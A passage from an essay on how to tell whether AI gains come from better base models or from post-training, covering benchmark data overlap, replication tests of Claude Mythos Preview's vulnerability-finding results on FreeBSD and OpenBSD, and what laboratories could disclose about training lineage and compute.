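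*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an earlier essay, also focuses on the choice of benchmark. It points out that Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that knowledge. A base model may therefore look stronger partly because its training text more closely resembles the test. The gain is real for anyone who wants help with maths or code, but it is weak evidence of improvement on tasks that the data didn't cover.

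### Searching a whole file or checking one function

Sometimes outsiders can run the older models but give them an easier task than the new model had. This happened after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had given the model a project's source code and asked it, in effect, to find a vulnerability.

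Within days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system that finds and fixes such flaws. AISLE isolated the relevant code for two of Anthropic's showcase examples, in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD, and gave it to eight models with some added context. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, found the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, although the prompt pointed towards the code behaviour that mattered, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes.

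Fort says plainly that these were not tests of finding flaws in a whole codebase. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing helped by giving the same models first the whole file and then only the relevant function. The table counts the runs, out of eight, in which a model's main finding for the FreeBSD flaw was in the right function:

| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
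|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 7 |

Part of this jump is automatic, because a model that sees only one function can hardly name another. The better evidence is that Opus and GPT-5.4 also described a key part of how the flaw worked in all eight runs, though no run earned Semgrep's top mark. On the OpenBSD flaw, Gemini failed every time, even when given the function. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* concludes that the models mostly failed on the single functions too. That is fair if success means a full explanation, but too harsh for the FreeBSD results.

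A model can also appear to find a flaw by calling everything flawed. When a reader raised this, Fort gave six models both the original FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired version. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. For the other five, the perfect detection rate is much weaker evidence that they can recognize the flaw, and in a search through thousands of functions they would raise so many false alarms that the real flaw would be hard to find.

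Fort replies that a good harness can do the narrowing and filtering. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models inside such a harness, but has not claimed to have done the same with the OpenBSD flaw. If the harness finds the right place to look, part of the result is due to the harness.

Neither company ran Mythos Preview, so their experiments can't measure its lead. Eight runs are also too few to detect a rare success reliably, since a model that finds a flaw in 10% of attempts would fail all eight 43% of the time. Tests that give every model the same task are more informative. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known browser flaws, Mythos Preview reached the most serious level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. That is good evidence that Mythos Preview leads in exploitation, but it doesn't show why. Anthropic says it did not explicitly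 train for these skills and that they came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, any of which could have come from pretraining or later.

### What a laboratory would have to publish

The easiest disclosure is each release's lineage. A company would name the checkpoint the release started from, any mid-training in between, and the other models whose outputs it trained on, since distillation can carry one model's gains into another. One sentence like Cursor's on Composer 2.5 would have ended months of argument about GPT-5.2. The company would then need to give the compute used at each stage, because "the same base" can describe a light update or training that used several times as much compute as the base itself.

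The company could next report results it probably already has. It could score the older and newer models in one harness at matching effort settings and plot each score against tokens. It could also test the checkpoints saved after pretraining, mid-training, SFT and RL, with a few worked examples in the prompt to prevent format errors. For tasks with a reliable checker, it could report each checkpoint's pass@k over hundreds of attempts.

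None of that separates a better base from post-training that happens to suit it. To do so, the company would have to train the two combinations it never released. SpaceXAI, for example, would give Grok 4.6's base the longer RL run that Grok 4.7 had, and give Grok 4.7's larger base only the RL that Grok 4.6 had. Two more full runs could be very expensive, so a company could do most of this on smaller models, as Cursor did with Qwen, and repeat one combination at full size to check that the pattern holds.

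A laboratory could publish these scores without releasing any weights, but doing so would still give competitors useful information about which kind of training works. To limit this, an outside evaluator with confidential access could check the results and report only each stage's share of the progress.
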